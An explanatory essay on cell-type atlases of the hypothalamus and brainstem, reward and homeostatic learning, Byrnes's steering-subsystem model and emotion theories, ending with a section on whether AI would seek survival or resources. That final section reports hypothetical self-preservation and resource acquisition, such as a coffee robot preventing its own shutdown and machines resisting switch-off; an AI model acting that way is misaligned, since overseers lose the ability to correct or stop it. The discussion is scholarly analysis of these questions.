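Researchers lose track of exactly where each cell was when they separate the cells, so they also study thin slices of intact brain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, chose 500 genes that distinguish the clusters well and imaged the RNA from those genes under a microscope in 59 slices of a mouse brain. They then matched each cell in the slices to the cluster it most resembled. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, used the same kind of imaging for more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, instead laid slices on beads a hundredth of a millimetre wide, which picked up RNA from the tissue touching them.

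The human data are coarser. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes an atlas based on about 100 places in the brains of three donors. Scientific American reports that all three were men, though the team also used one piece of motor cortex from a woman. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) combines the hypothalamic cells from that atlas with new samples from eight other donors.

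| Atlas | Part of the brain | Cells or nuclei | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Whole mouse brain | 4.0 million | 5,322 |
| Langlieb and colleagues | Whole mouse brain | 4.4 million | 4,998 |
| Allen Institute | Whole human brain | More than 3 million | 461, or 3,313 at a finer level |
| Tadross and colleagues | Human hypothalamus | 433,369 | 452 |

In mice, Langlieb and colleagues found the greatest variety of cells in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. The PAG was among the most varied structures. In Yao's atlas, the excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and related areas formed 517 clusters, compared with 1,431 for the excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

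The human brain shows a similar pattern. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the human brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which surprised Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the human atlas. Most neurons in these regions fell into one broad group that her team nicknamed "splatter" neurons because they looked scattered on a plot. That group contained about a third of the 3,313 finer clusters.

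### Chen and Macosko's argument

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who helped make the Langlieb atlas, proposed an explanation in February 2026. They compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types. In the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, a region with many more neurons has only slightly more types. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a forebrain region that receives output from the striatum), the number of types rises much faster with the number of neurons.

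Chen and Macosko describe both relationships as power laws, in which the number of cell types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. They put the exponent below 1 for the cortex and its group, and above 1 for the deep regions. As a hypothetical example, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types if the exponent were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

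Their explanation is that the two groups of regions do different kinds of work. The cortex learns, and the same learning circuit can handle faces, music or mathematics depending on the signals it receives. Evolution could therefore enlarge the human cortex by copying existing circuits. Each innate behaviour, however, needs its own instructions. For swallowing, for example, the medulla must activate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway, and a swallowing circuit can't be used to detect thirst. They compare such circuits to the part of a business program that handles tax rules, where a programmer must write each case separately. Borrowing terms from the researcher Steven Byrnes, they call the deep regions a "steering subsystem" and the others a "learning subsystem".

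The explanation fits the experiments in which particular cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem produce hunger, nausea, flight or attack, but the evidence for the scaling laws is weaker. The published comparison is between regions of the mouse brain, so it cannot show how the number of cell types changed as brains grew larger during evolution.

### Does variety indicate drives?

The number of cell types depends partly on how researchers define clusters. Langlieb and colleagues kept dividing groups of cells until fewer than three clear genetic markers separated the parts, and a stricter rule would have produced fewer types. Although the two mouse atlases have similar totals, Yao and colleagues found 39 clusters of dopamine cells in the midbrain's main dopamine group alone, while Langlieb and colleagues found 13 in the whole brain. In humans, an atlas of the hypothalamus has almost as many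 clusters as an atlas of the entire brain has at its coarser level.

More data can also lead researchers to propose more cell types. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reports that the number of proposed types for one class of inhibitory neuron in the cortex doubled or tripled from one study to the next. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type".

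The ranking of regions by variety of cell types is more reliable than the totals. Two teams using different methods both found the most variety in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Uneven sampling doesn't explain this ranking, since Yao and colleagues analysed far more cells from the cortex and related areas but found only an intermediate number of clusters there. They may also have undercounted types in the brainstem, because its large neurons are easily damaged when researchers separate the cells.

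However, the cell types in these deep regions are less distinct than Chen and Macosko's description of "bespoke" cells suggests. In Yao's atlas, they differed from one another in fewer genes than cortical types did. A single area of cortex also contained more clusters than many nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The deep regions are varied largely because they contain many small nuclei with their own local cells.

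The nuclei may have different clusters because they do different jobs. But gene activity in an adult neuron partly reflects where the neuron formed in the embryo, so two nuclei whose cells formed in different places could have different clusters even if those cells do similar work.

Specialised cells can also be unrelated to drives. Chen and Macosko mention the retina, which has dozens of known types of neuron, many of which perform their own visual calculation. This circuitry is purpose-built, but it is not the source of hunger or fear. Similarly, the brainstem controls breathing, posture and chewing, and the hypothalamus controls the release of hormones. Some of the most varied regions in the Langlieb atlas belong to the reticular formation, much of which helps to control movement.

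All this is compatible with Chen and Macosko's theory, because the theory covers reflexes as well as drives. But it means that we can't tell how much of the variety serves drives by counting cell types. Differences in gene activity don't show what a cell does, either. For example, a list of the active genes in the ESR1 cells would not have revealed that those cells can make a male mouse mount or attack.

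Atlases are useful for choosing which cells to test. Langlieb and colleagues calculated that for 93% of their clusters, a small combination of genes, typically three, was enough to single out the cells. Researchers could use these combinations to target light-sensitive proteins to cells that no one has yet studied.

The atlases also place the drives in both the brainstem and the forebrain, so any boundary between purpose-built and general circuits would run through the forebrain. Two of the three regions in Chen and Macosko's steering subsystem, the hypothalamus and pallidum, belong to the forebrain. Yao and colleagues found that cells in part of the amygdala closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, so they analysed the two groups together.

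### The PAG in lampreys

Comparing species helps show how old these brain structures are. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 500 million years ago. If a lamprey and a mouse have the same structure, both probably inherited it from an ancestor that lived before the split.

In 2017 Sten Grillner and his colleagues reported that lampreys have a region corresponding to the mammalian PAG. It lies in the same part of the midbrain and sends fibres to brainstem cells that control movement through the spinal cord. The evidence is anatomical and chemical, so it is strong evidence that the structure is ancient but weaker evidence that it has always organised flight and defence.

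Lampreys also have a hypothalamus, a version of the striatum and a small pallium, the part of the forebrain that develops into the cortex in mammals. In 2015, Grillner's group found that electrically stimulating the lamprey pallium could move the animal's eyes, mouth and body. The PAG and the main parts of the forebrain that work with it are therefore all very old.

### The triune brain

This history contradicts the well-known "triune brain" theory. From the 1960s, the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean argued that the human brain consists of three layers that evolved one after another. In his account, the oldest layer, which he called reptilian, produced routines such as defending territory and displaying to rivals. Early mammals added the limbic system, which includes the amygdala and hypothalamus, and with it emotion and parental care. Later mammals added the large neocortex, which made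 reasoning possible.

MacLean had some experimental evidence linking displays to evolutionarily old brain structures. Male squirrel monkeys perform a ritual display when they see another monkey or their own reflection, and damage to the pallidum could abolish it. MacLean's reptilian layer consisted mainly of the striatum and pallidum, which are in the forebrain, so popular accounts that equate the "reptile brain" with the brainstem do not match his theory.

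Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen explain why specialists in brain evolution reject the theory in *Your brain is not an onion with a tiny reptile inside* (2020). Mammals and modern reptiles have evolved separately from a common ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. All vertebrates have the same major brain divisions, including a forebrain, so mammals did not add one. Evolution mostly changed the size, cells and connections of parts that already existed. The layered neocortex is distinctive of mammals, but it evolved from a pallium that their ancestors already had.

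Cell atlases provide a more detailed test of MacLean's theory. In 2022 David Hain, Gilles Laurent and their colleagues compared neurons from the brains of mice and a lizard, the bearded dragon. The two animals shared broad classes of neuron across the brain, but within those classes some types were similar and others had diverged. If MacLean were right, the old regions would contain mostly shared types and the new regions mostly unfamiliar ones. The researchers concluded that the brain does not divide neatly into ancestral and new areas.

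Researchers agree less about how much the deep regions have changed. Yao and colleagues suggest the cell types there have changed little, because mistakes in circuits for feeding or reproduction would be harmful. Chen and Macosko think new types keep evolving there, because an animal with the right innate response does not have to learn it through dangerous experience.

Findings from the human hypothalamus give some support to Chen and Macosko. Tadross and colleagues could not match 131 of 413 human neuron clusters (32%) to any cluster in mice, partly because the human and mouse samples covered somewhat different areas. But among neurons from the middle of the hypothalamus, which both samples covered well, the share without a match was still 33%. These cells may have arisen in the human line, been lost in the mouse line, or persisted in both lines while their gene activity diverged. A comparison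 of two species cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Matching cell types can also differ between species. In mice, the POMC neurons that respond to leptin are largely separate from those with receptors for GLP-1, the hormone that the obesity drug semaglutide imitates. In people, one cluster of POMC neurons has receptors for both hormones. Such differences could change how hormones or drugs affect a drive, even when the circuit keeps its basic role.

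### Why old drive circuits are not a "reptile brain"

A looser version of MacLean's idea might still be defensible. There is good evidence that people share circuits for hunger, flight and aggression with very distantly related animals, and that these circuits can produce urges that conflict with a person's plans. It does not follow that the circuits form a primitive layer that newer parts of the brain have to hold in check.

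Some circuits shared across species, such as those for hunger and attack, include the hypothalamus, which is part of the forebrain. The shared circuits are therefore not confined to a bottom layer of the brain. When the prefrontal cortex restrains aggression, it adjusts a circuit that included the forebrain long before mammals existed.

These old circuits have also adapted to each species' way of life. Even two closely related species of deer mouse differ in how the periaqueductal gray (PAG) controls flight.

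Some inherited drives are neither selfish nor violent. Crocodiles guard their nests and carry their young in their mouths, although MacLean associated parental care with mammals. In mice, cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus promote care of pups. Chen and Macosko also attribute compassion, social bonding and curiosity to the steering subsystem, though the evidence for particular cells is much better for hunger than for compassion.

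## How fixed signals could become learned motives

The hypothalamus responds to salty blood, but it does not represent concepts such as a mortgage or a promotion. People learn these concepts over years, and their genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Yet a letter from the bank can make someone's heart race, and a rival's promotion can upset them. If inborn drives contribute to these reactions, something must connect the learned concept to the inborn signal.

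Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose terms Chen and Macosko borrowed, calls this a "symbol grounding problem" in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025). He argues that genes can't link the concept of a mortgage to a fear circuit, because no particular neurons represent mortgages at birth. Learning could make the link, but only if some signal in the brain indicates which links are right.

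### Dopamine as a teaching signal

The best-understood signal of this kind comes from dopamine cells in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired when the light came on and hardly responded to the juice. If no juice followed, the cells fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

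In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern resembles the "prediction error" in a method of machine learning called temporal difference learning:

prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment, V is the learner's prediction of future reward, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction of the error. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the monkey expects nothing at first, and the fraction is a tenth. The first drop produces an error of 1 and raises the prediction to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. Eventually the juice causes almost no error, but the light still causes a large one because it comes without warning and raises the prediction from 0 to nearly 1.

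In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues tested whether these bursts cause learning. Once rats have learned that a tone predicts sugar water, they normally learn little about a light that is later added to the tone, because the sugar water no longer surprises them. When the researchers used optogenetics to activate dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the light as well.

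Value can spread backwards in this way from food to the money that buys it, and from money to a job offer. But the formula takes the reward r as given, so it doesn't explain why juice is rewarding, or why it becomes less rewarding after a long drink.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He thinks dopamine mainly produces wanting. His rats without dopamine no longer sought food but still reacted normally to a sweet taste, so they had apparently lost wanting but kept liking.

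Animals can also want something more without enjoying it more. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats. The rats ate more, but their faces showed no more pleasure at the taste, and if anything slightly more disgust. This helps explain why rats worked for a current that made them eat, since the current could make food more attractive without making it more enjoyable. A similar split between wanting and enjoyment may also explain why some patients on dopamine drugs keep gambling when they lose.

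Wanting also depends on the body's current needs. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

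If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, they should have avoided it until they tried the salt again and liked it. They must also have learned that the lever predicted salt in particular, and some part of the brain must have combined that prediction with the body's new need. A single prediction of reward is therefore not enough to explain motivation.

### Reward as a return to a setpoint

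Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for how reward could depend on need. They describe the body by a set of variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with an ideal level called its setpoint. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its setpoints together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

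The current level of the first variable is h₁ and its setpoint is h₁*. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows and how different needs combine. If an outcome changes the body's state from H to H + K, the reward is the fall in distance:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The simplest case has one variable, with n = 2 and m = 1, so the distance is the deficit squared. Suppose a meal supplies 4 units of energy.

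| Deficit before the meal | Distance before | Distance after | Reward by the setpoint formula | Reward at 1 per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 | 4 |

The last meal takes the animal 4 units past its setpoint, which is as bad as being 4 units short, so the meal acts as a punishment. In contrast, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each unit gained receives 4 from every meal, no matter how many it has already eaten.

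The formula also implies that animals will be cautious. At a deficit of 10, a meal of 8 units is worth 96 and a meal of 4 is worth 64. A guaranteed meal of 4 is therefore better than an even chance of 8 or nothing, which is worth 48 on average.

If m is greater than 1, one need can also reduce the value of meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the figures in the table stay the same for an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. But if the animal with a food deficit of 10 also has a water deficit of 10, the meal is worth about 35 instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why one pressing need makes other rewards less attractive.

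They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint over time, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that condition, the gains and losses cancel out. An animal that let its deficit grow from 0 to 10 and then recovered would lose 100 and gain 100, for the same total as if it had stayed healthy. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, a recovery one step later is worth only 90, which leaves the animal with a net loss of 10.

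A learner with this reward can act before a need arises. The model reproduces the results of an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves when they noticed the cue.

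Food is rewarding before it is digested, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's benefit from its taste. This fits another experiment, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. The idea could also explain why animals seek saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no calories.

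The model has more trouble explaining why the dogs kept eating after receiving a full day's calories through a vein. In the model, satiation depends on the body's real state, so they should have stopped. Perhaps their brains were monitoring something the infusion bypassed, such as how full the stomach was.

No one has shown that the brain computes this particular distance, either. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the formula to how dopamine responses to salt change with the body's need for it, but doesn't identify which circuits would do the calculation. Some brain activity predicts the body's internal state, but that activity could represent either the state itself or the resulting drive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes how the brain might adjust learned values when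 the body's needs change.

The formula is most plausible for food, water, salt and warmth. The body has no setpoint for money, so the model needs an extra step to explain why people want it.

### Byrnes's model of learned predictors

Byrnes tries to explain how fixed signals could become learned motives. His model divides the brain into two interacting parts, a "steering subsystem" (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) and a "learning subsystem" (which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum).

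1. The steering subsystem detects a few important things with its own inborn circuits, such as pain, a sweet taste or a scuttling movement. It responds with bodily reactions and with signals that something is good or bad.
2. The cortex meanwhile learns a model of the world, including concepts such as "spider" and "rent". It does this largely by predicting what the senses will report next.
3. Small groups of cells, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, receive input from the cortex. Each group learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as a racing heart. Byrnes calls these groups "thought assessors", and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.
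4. When the real signal arrives, it corrects the prediction. Connections from cortical cells that helped to predict the signal grow stronger, and others weaken.
5. When no real signal arrives, the steering subsystem can act on the prediction as if it were true. A thought alone can then cause the reaction.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, another of Byrnes's essays, uses the fear of spiders as an example. At first, only a moving shape sets off the alarm. After some experience, the words "there's a spider behind you" set it off too, though no inborn circuit could understand them. Byrnes adds that the inborn reaction draws attention to the spider; otherwise, the brain might connect the alarm to whatever the person had been daydreaming about.

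The fifth step lets a distant outcome motivate someone before it happens. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2024), Byrnes imagines feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. He gets no warmer for about 30 seconds, but the predicted comfort keeps him walking until the warmth arrives and confirms the prediction.

One of the predictors estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. People tend to keep and act on thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. The other predictors can indicate what kind of thing is coming. In the salt experiment, the predicted valence of the lever would have been negative, but a separate prediction of a salty taste could have led the hypothalamus to override it.

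### The fear of losing one's savings

Byrnes's model could explain a fear of losing one's savings in much the same way. For example, a girl's parents might fall behind with the rent. The flat is cold, her parents shout, and the family has to leave. Her inborn circuits respond to the cold and the shouting with stress hormones and a pounding heart. Meanwhile, her cortex is learning what rent is and that her parents can't pay it. The cells that predict alarm strengthen their connections from the cortical cells that were active shortly beforehand, including those that represent having no money.

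Thirty years later she has savings, and a friend asks her to invest them in a restaurant. She pictures the restaurant closing, which activates some of the same cortical cells. The predictors signal alarm. Her hypothalamus and brainstem receive no signals that contradict the prediction, so her heart speeds up, although she is sitting in a warm kitchen. The plan now feels bad, so she drops it. The thought of leaving the money in the bank feels better, so she does that instead.

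Her hypothalamus needed only a prediction of alarm in a form its fixed circuits could use, not a concept of money. This would also explain why some people never feel they have enough money to be safe. A meal can take the body past a setpoint, but someone with a large fortune can still imagine a disaster that would wipe it out.

On this account, the fear should fade if losing money repeatedly turned out to be harmless. Byrnes gives a similar example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, and after about 15 minutes of terror the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes suggests that an inborn circuit shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and that this corrected the predictors. This explanation is probably incomplete, because fears that people and animals lose in experiments often return later, so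 the original association seems to survive alongside the new learning.

Reactions to a rival's promotion are harder to explain, because the inborn circuit has to respond to someone else's good fortune. Byrnes suggests that thinking about another person's joy activates some of the same cortical cells as feeling joy oneself, and so produces a brief, weak prediction of joy. If the steering subsystem can also detect that the thought is about another person, it could treat the prediction as information about how that person feels. A very simple envy circuit would then produce a negative signal whenever someone else is happy and the person thinking about them is not. Byrnes calls this version massively oversimplified, and argues for the general mechanism partly because he can't think of another.

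### Evidence and conjecture

Some parts of the model are well supported. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to particular threats and needs, and dopamine cells help animals learn what predicts a reward. The variety of cell types in these regions also fits the model, though it provides little evidence about the predictors.

An essay in Asterisk by a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes adds evidence from other animals. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises until it can copy it. Its dopamine cells respond according to whether each note moves closer to or further from the memorised song, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. A reward signal can therefore depend on what the animal has learned and on its social situation. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine cell send signals to different compartments of a learning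 centre called the mushroom body, which suggests that a brain can use many separate teaching signals at once.

No one has yet shown that a mammal's brain contains hundreds of predictors of the kind Byrnes describes, or that the hypothalamus switches between using their output and overriding it. Byrnes says he has no "smoking-gun proof". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he is very confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, but calls his particular circuits for social feelings speculative. He seems right to be less sure of the circuits, though "very confident" overstates the evidence for the predictors. Researchers could test for the predictors directly by finding amygdala cells that predict one reaction, such as freezing, and blocking only the signal that is supposed to train them. If Byrnes is right, the animal should fail to connect new cues with freezing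 but still learn other reactions normally.

Byrnes also claims that every human desire, including the desire for justice, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. One of his arguments, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, is that a game-playing program whose reward was always zero would never start to fight for justice. This is a good reason to think that motivation has to start from some kind of reward, but it doesn't show that all the brain's rewards start in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Curiosity, for example, might depend on how the cortex processes its own prediction errors.

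### Do the amygdala and cortex learn from scratch?

The most doubtful part of the model is where Byrnes draws the line between its two halves. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and at least much of the amygdala, "learns from scratch", meaning that until these parts learn something, their outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones. Genes can still supply the learning rules and the large-scale wiring.

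Byrnes gives several arguments for this. Newborn babies' movements seem to depend mainly on structures below the cortex. Different areas of cortex look alike, as one would expect if they all ran similar learning processes on different inputs. In some regions, neighbouring cells seem to receive random mixtures of inputs, which the next cells could use only by learning what they mean. But Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has explained by assuming the idea, which is weaker evidence for readers who find those explanations less convincing. He expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains specialised inborn systems.

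The amygdala is the clearest problem, because some inborn reactions depend on it. In 2014 Cory Root, Richard Axel and their colleagues studied mice's inborn reactions to smells, including their avoidance of a chemical from fox droppings. Silencing the input to the cortical amygdala disrupted these reactions. When the researchers used light to reactivate the cells that had responded to a smell, the mice behaved as if they were smelling it again.

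Byrnes could accept that the outputs of these cells are inborn, because he already thinks that genes connect small groups of amygdala cells to particular targets and that only the events that activate them are learned. But the mice did not need to learn that the fox smell was dangerous, so the input seems to be inborn too. He allows for minor exceptions, but an inborn response to predators is not minor for a mouse. It would be more accurate to treat the amygdala as a mixture, since some of its cells closely resemble those of the hypothalamus, as Yao and colleagues found, while others change a great deal when an animal learns to fear a tone.

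The evidence on the cortex is more favourable to Byrnes. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they did develop patches that respond to hands. But in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and his colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces. The faces activated roughly the same area that responds to faces in sighted people.

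These results suggest that experience creates the response to faces, while early connections help determine where it develops. Byrnes can count those connections as inborn architecture, but they make his grounding problem a little easier. If cells for faces reliably develop in one place, genes could connect that place to an inborn circuit without specifying what any particular cell will learn. Genes couldn't do the same for mortgages, which are far too recent for such a connection to have evolved.

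The model does not depend on such a strict division, because learned predictors could connect money with alarm even if parts of the amygdala and cortex were useful from the start.

### Panksepp, LeDoux and Barrett on emotion

The discussion so far has described the fear of losing one's savings as a racing heart and a rejected plan. The woman in the example would also say she felt afraid, and researchers disagree about where that feeling comes from.

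Panksepp proposed seven emotional systems below the cortex, named SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (distress at separation) and PLAY. He thought each produces both a pattern of behaviour and a raw feeling. LeDoux agrees that inborn circuits organise defence, but attributes the feeling to the cortex. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the whole brain constructs each emotion by using concepts from past experience to interpret what is happening in the body, and that "fear" therefore has no circuit of its own.

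If Panksepp is right, stimulating the same deep structure should produce similar emotions in different individuals and even different species, and emotional behaviour should survive the loss of the cortex. Much of the evidence fits. Stimulating the PAG makes animals flee and makes people feel terror, and Panksepp and his colleagues found that young rats without a cortex still play-fight. The details of his list are less convincing. FEAR, for instance, looks like several systems, since different threats activate largely separate pathways. Van Heijst and colleagues report that supporters of a related theory agree on at least five basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Of these, happiness and disgust have no obvious place among Panksepp's seven systems.

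LeDoux's view predicts that reactions and feelings can occur without each other. The volunteers who drank more after seeing hidden happy faces fit this prediction, though Berridge would call their reaction an unfelt emotion. Drugs that make animals less timid have also often failed to relieve people's anxiety, which would be less surprising if timidity and anxious feelings depended on partly different circuits. S.M.'s panic without an amygdala shows that the amygdala is not essential for feeling fear, but it doesn't support LeDoux's view over Panksepp's, because her brainstem and cortex were both working.

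The same difficulty affects the reports of terror from patients with electrodes in the PAG. Panksepp would locate the feeling near the electrode. LeDoux could reply that the current caused a defensive reaction and that the patient's cortex then produced the feeling of terror. To decide between the two views, researchers would need a person who has lost the relevant cortex but can still report feelings.

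Barrett's theory predicts that the same emotion will look different from one occasion to the next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotions?* reports her argument that people sometimes scowl when they aren't angry and pout when they aren't sad. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and their colleagues combined many brain-scanning studies and found no region that was active for only one emotion. Scans can't separate neighbouring cells with different effects, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

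Experiments that control particular cells show that specific inborn circuits produce flight, attack and eating. These results count against the view that such behaviours have no dedicated circuits, but Barrett doesn't hold that view. She accepts that animals have circuits for freezing and fleeing, but denies that such a circuit amounts to fear. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes similarly concludes that Barrett and Ekman, the best-known defender of basic emotions, contradict each other much less than they think.

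Barrett's account is strongest for emotions that depend on a complex understanding of a situation, such as envy of a rival or worry about a pension. Two people may have the same racing heart before they invest their savings, but one may call it dread and the other excitement. An inborn circuit could explain the racing heart, but not why the two people describe it differently.

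## Whether an AI without these structures would seek survival or resources

An AI system has no hypothalamus or PAG. If these structures are part of why people want to survive and acquire things, an AI without them might not seek survival or resources.

### Hawkins's argument

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that a machine built like the neocortex could understand the world without caring whether it stayed on. He divides the brain into an "old brain", the source of emotions and survival drives, and the neocortex, which learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which can show a traveller two roads to a town but doesn't make anyone want to go there. Evolution gave animals the desire to live, but engineers don't need to copy it, and Hawkins writes that machines will lack human-like drives "unless we purposely put them there".

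Hawkins accepts that such a machine would do nothing useful by itself. Designers would have to give it a physical or virtual body, goals and safeguards, much as they build modern cars to brake before a collision whatever the driver is doing. He worries more about machines that copy themselves, because copying allows evolution. He thinks it improbable that a machine would pursue a harmful goal and resist correction, because it would have to accept its first request, ignore all later ones and control enough of the world's resources to keep people from stopping it.

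A 2023 paper in the journal AI and Ethics gives a fuller version of the argument. It proposes "tool AIs" built around an artificial neocortex, each of which would answer questions in one field, such as medicine or law, and leave people to act on the answers. It argues that these tools would form no goals of their own because the neocortex needs emotions to form goals, and emotions arise outside it.

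### Does the cortex need emotions to form goals?

The premise that emotions arise outside the neocortex is well supported for emotional behaviour, since rats without a cortex still eat, fight and mate. It is less well supported for feelings, which LeDoux attributes to the cortex and Barrett to the whole brain. The 2023 paper takes its list of emotions from Panksepp, so it relies on one side of that dispute. The dispute may not matter much for a machine, which could perhaps pursue something without feeling anything.

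The other premise is weaker, and the paper itself says neuroscience supports it only indirectly. It cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had lost much of their emotion through brain damage. They could still reason well but made disastrous decisions and sometimes could not decide at all. In the best-known cases, however, the damage was in the prefrontal cortex, so these patients do not show what an intact cortex would do without the structures below it. They also still had goals, even if they pursued them badly.

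The paper also gives some examples involving virtual reality. In one, a person on a virtual roller coaster intends to enjoy the whole ride but starts to feel sick and takes off the goggles. The feeling created a new goal, but this doesn't show that goals can never arise without feelings. To support that broader claim, the paper returns to Hawkins's idea that the cortex contains only map-like models, which assumes much of what the paper needs to prove.

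An experiment on an isolated cortex would be hard to interpret, because the cortex depends on the brainstem to stay awake. The best evidence for the premise probably comes from Berridge's rats, which stopped seeking food after they lost nearly all their dopamine. A rat's cortex evidently can't motivate it to eat without dopamine from the midbrain.

Even if both premises are true of brains, a machine could get its goals from somewhere else. The paper's proposed tools would have two permanent goals, to learn about the world and to answer questions, which the designers would build outside the artificial neocortex. The paper argues that the steps towards an answer would not become lasting subgoals. It also concedes that a tool might pick up "unintentional" goals from its teachers, and relies on testing and supervision to catch them.

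### Survival and resources as means to an end

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a machine with no survival drive could still try to survive. Whatever its goal, a machine is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. Survival and resources would then be instrumental goals, as money can be for people. Chace makes this objection to Hawkins in *A new theory of intelligence*, and adds that an intelligent machine with no goals would be rather pointless.

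The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and has a 90% chance of succeeding if it stays on. Someone is about to switch it off. The robot can expect 0 points if it allows this and 0.9 if it prevents it, so a robot that maximises its expected points will prevent it. The calculation involves no fear and no wish to live. The subgoal of staying on is also temporary, because it matters only until the coffee arrives. This is a problem for the 2023 paper, which treats temporary steps as harmless.

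The same reasoning applies to resources. A spare coffee machine might raise the robot's chance of success from 90% to 95%, and a second spare might raise it to 96%. The gains shrink, but if acquiring things has no downside, a robot with no other goals has no reason to stop. For a similar reason, people may find it hard to feel they have enough money.

The argument assumes that the machine plans ahead, understands that shutdown would stop it, can resist, and cares about little besides its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the last assumption. A machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want. If the coffee robot also loses 2 points for defying a request to shut down, resistance is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it will comply. Survival can therefore help a machine achieve one goal but still conflict with its goals taken together.

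Uncertainty can also make a machine accept shutdown, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues showed in 2017. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and would stop only a bad one, letting the owner use the off switch raises the average to 6. This gain disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good, and an owner who often makes mistakes could give it a reason to resist shutdown.

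In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show mathematically why a trained machine might resist shutdown. They considered a machine in a situation its training had not covered, and assumed it was equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with that training. For each goal that makes shutdown the best choice, there is another that swaps the value of being off with the value of a state the machine can keep returning to. This second goal is equally consistent with the training, but it favours staying on if the machine cares enough about the future. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

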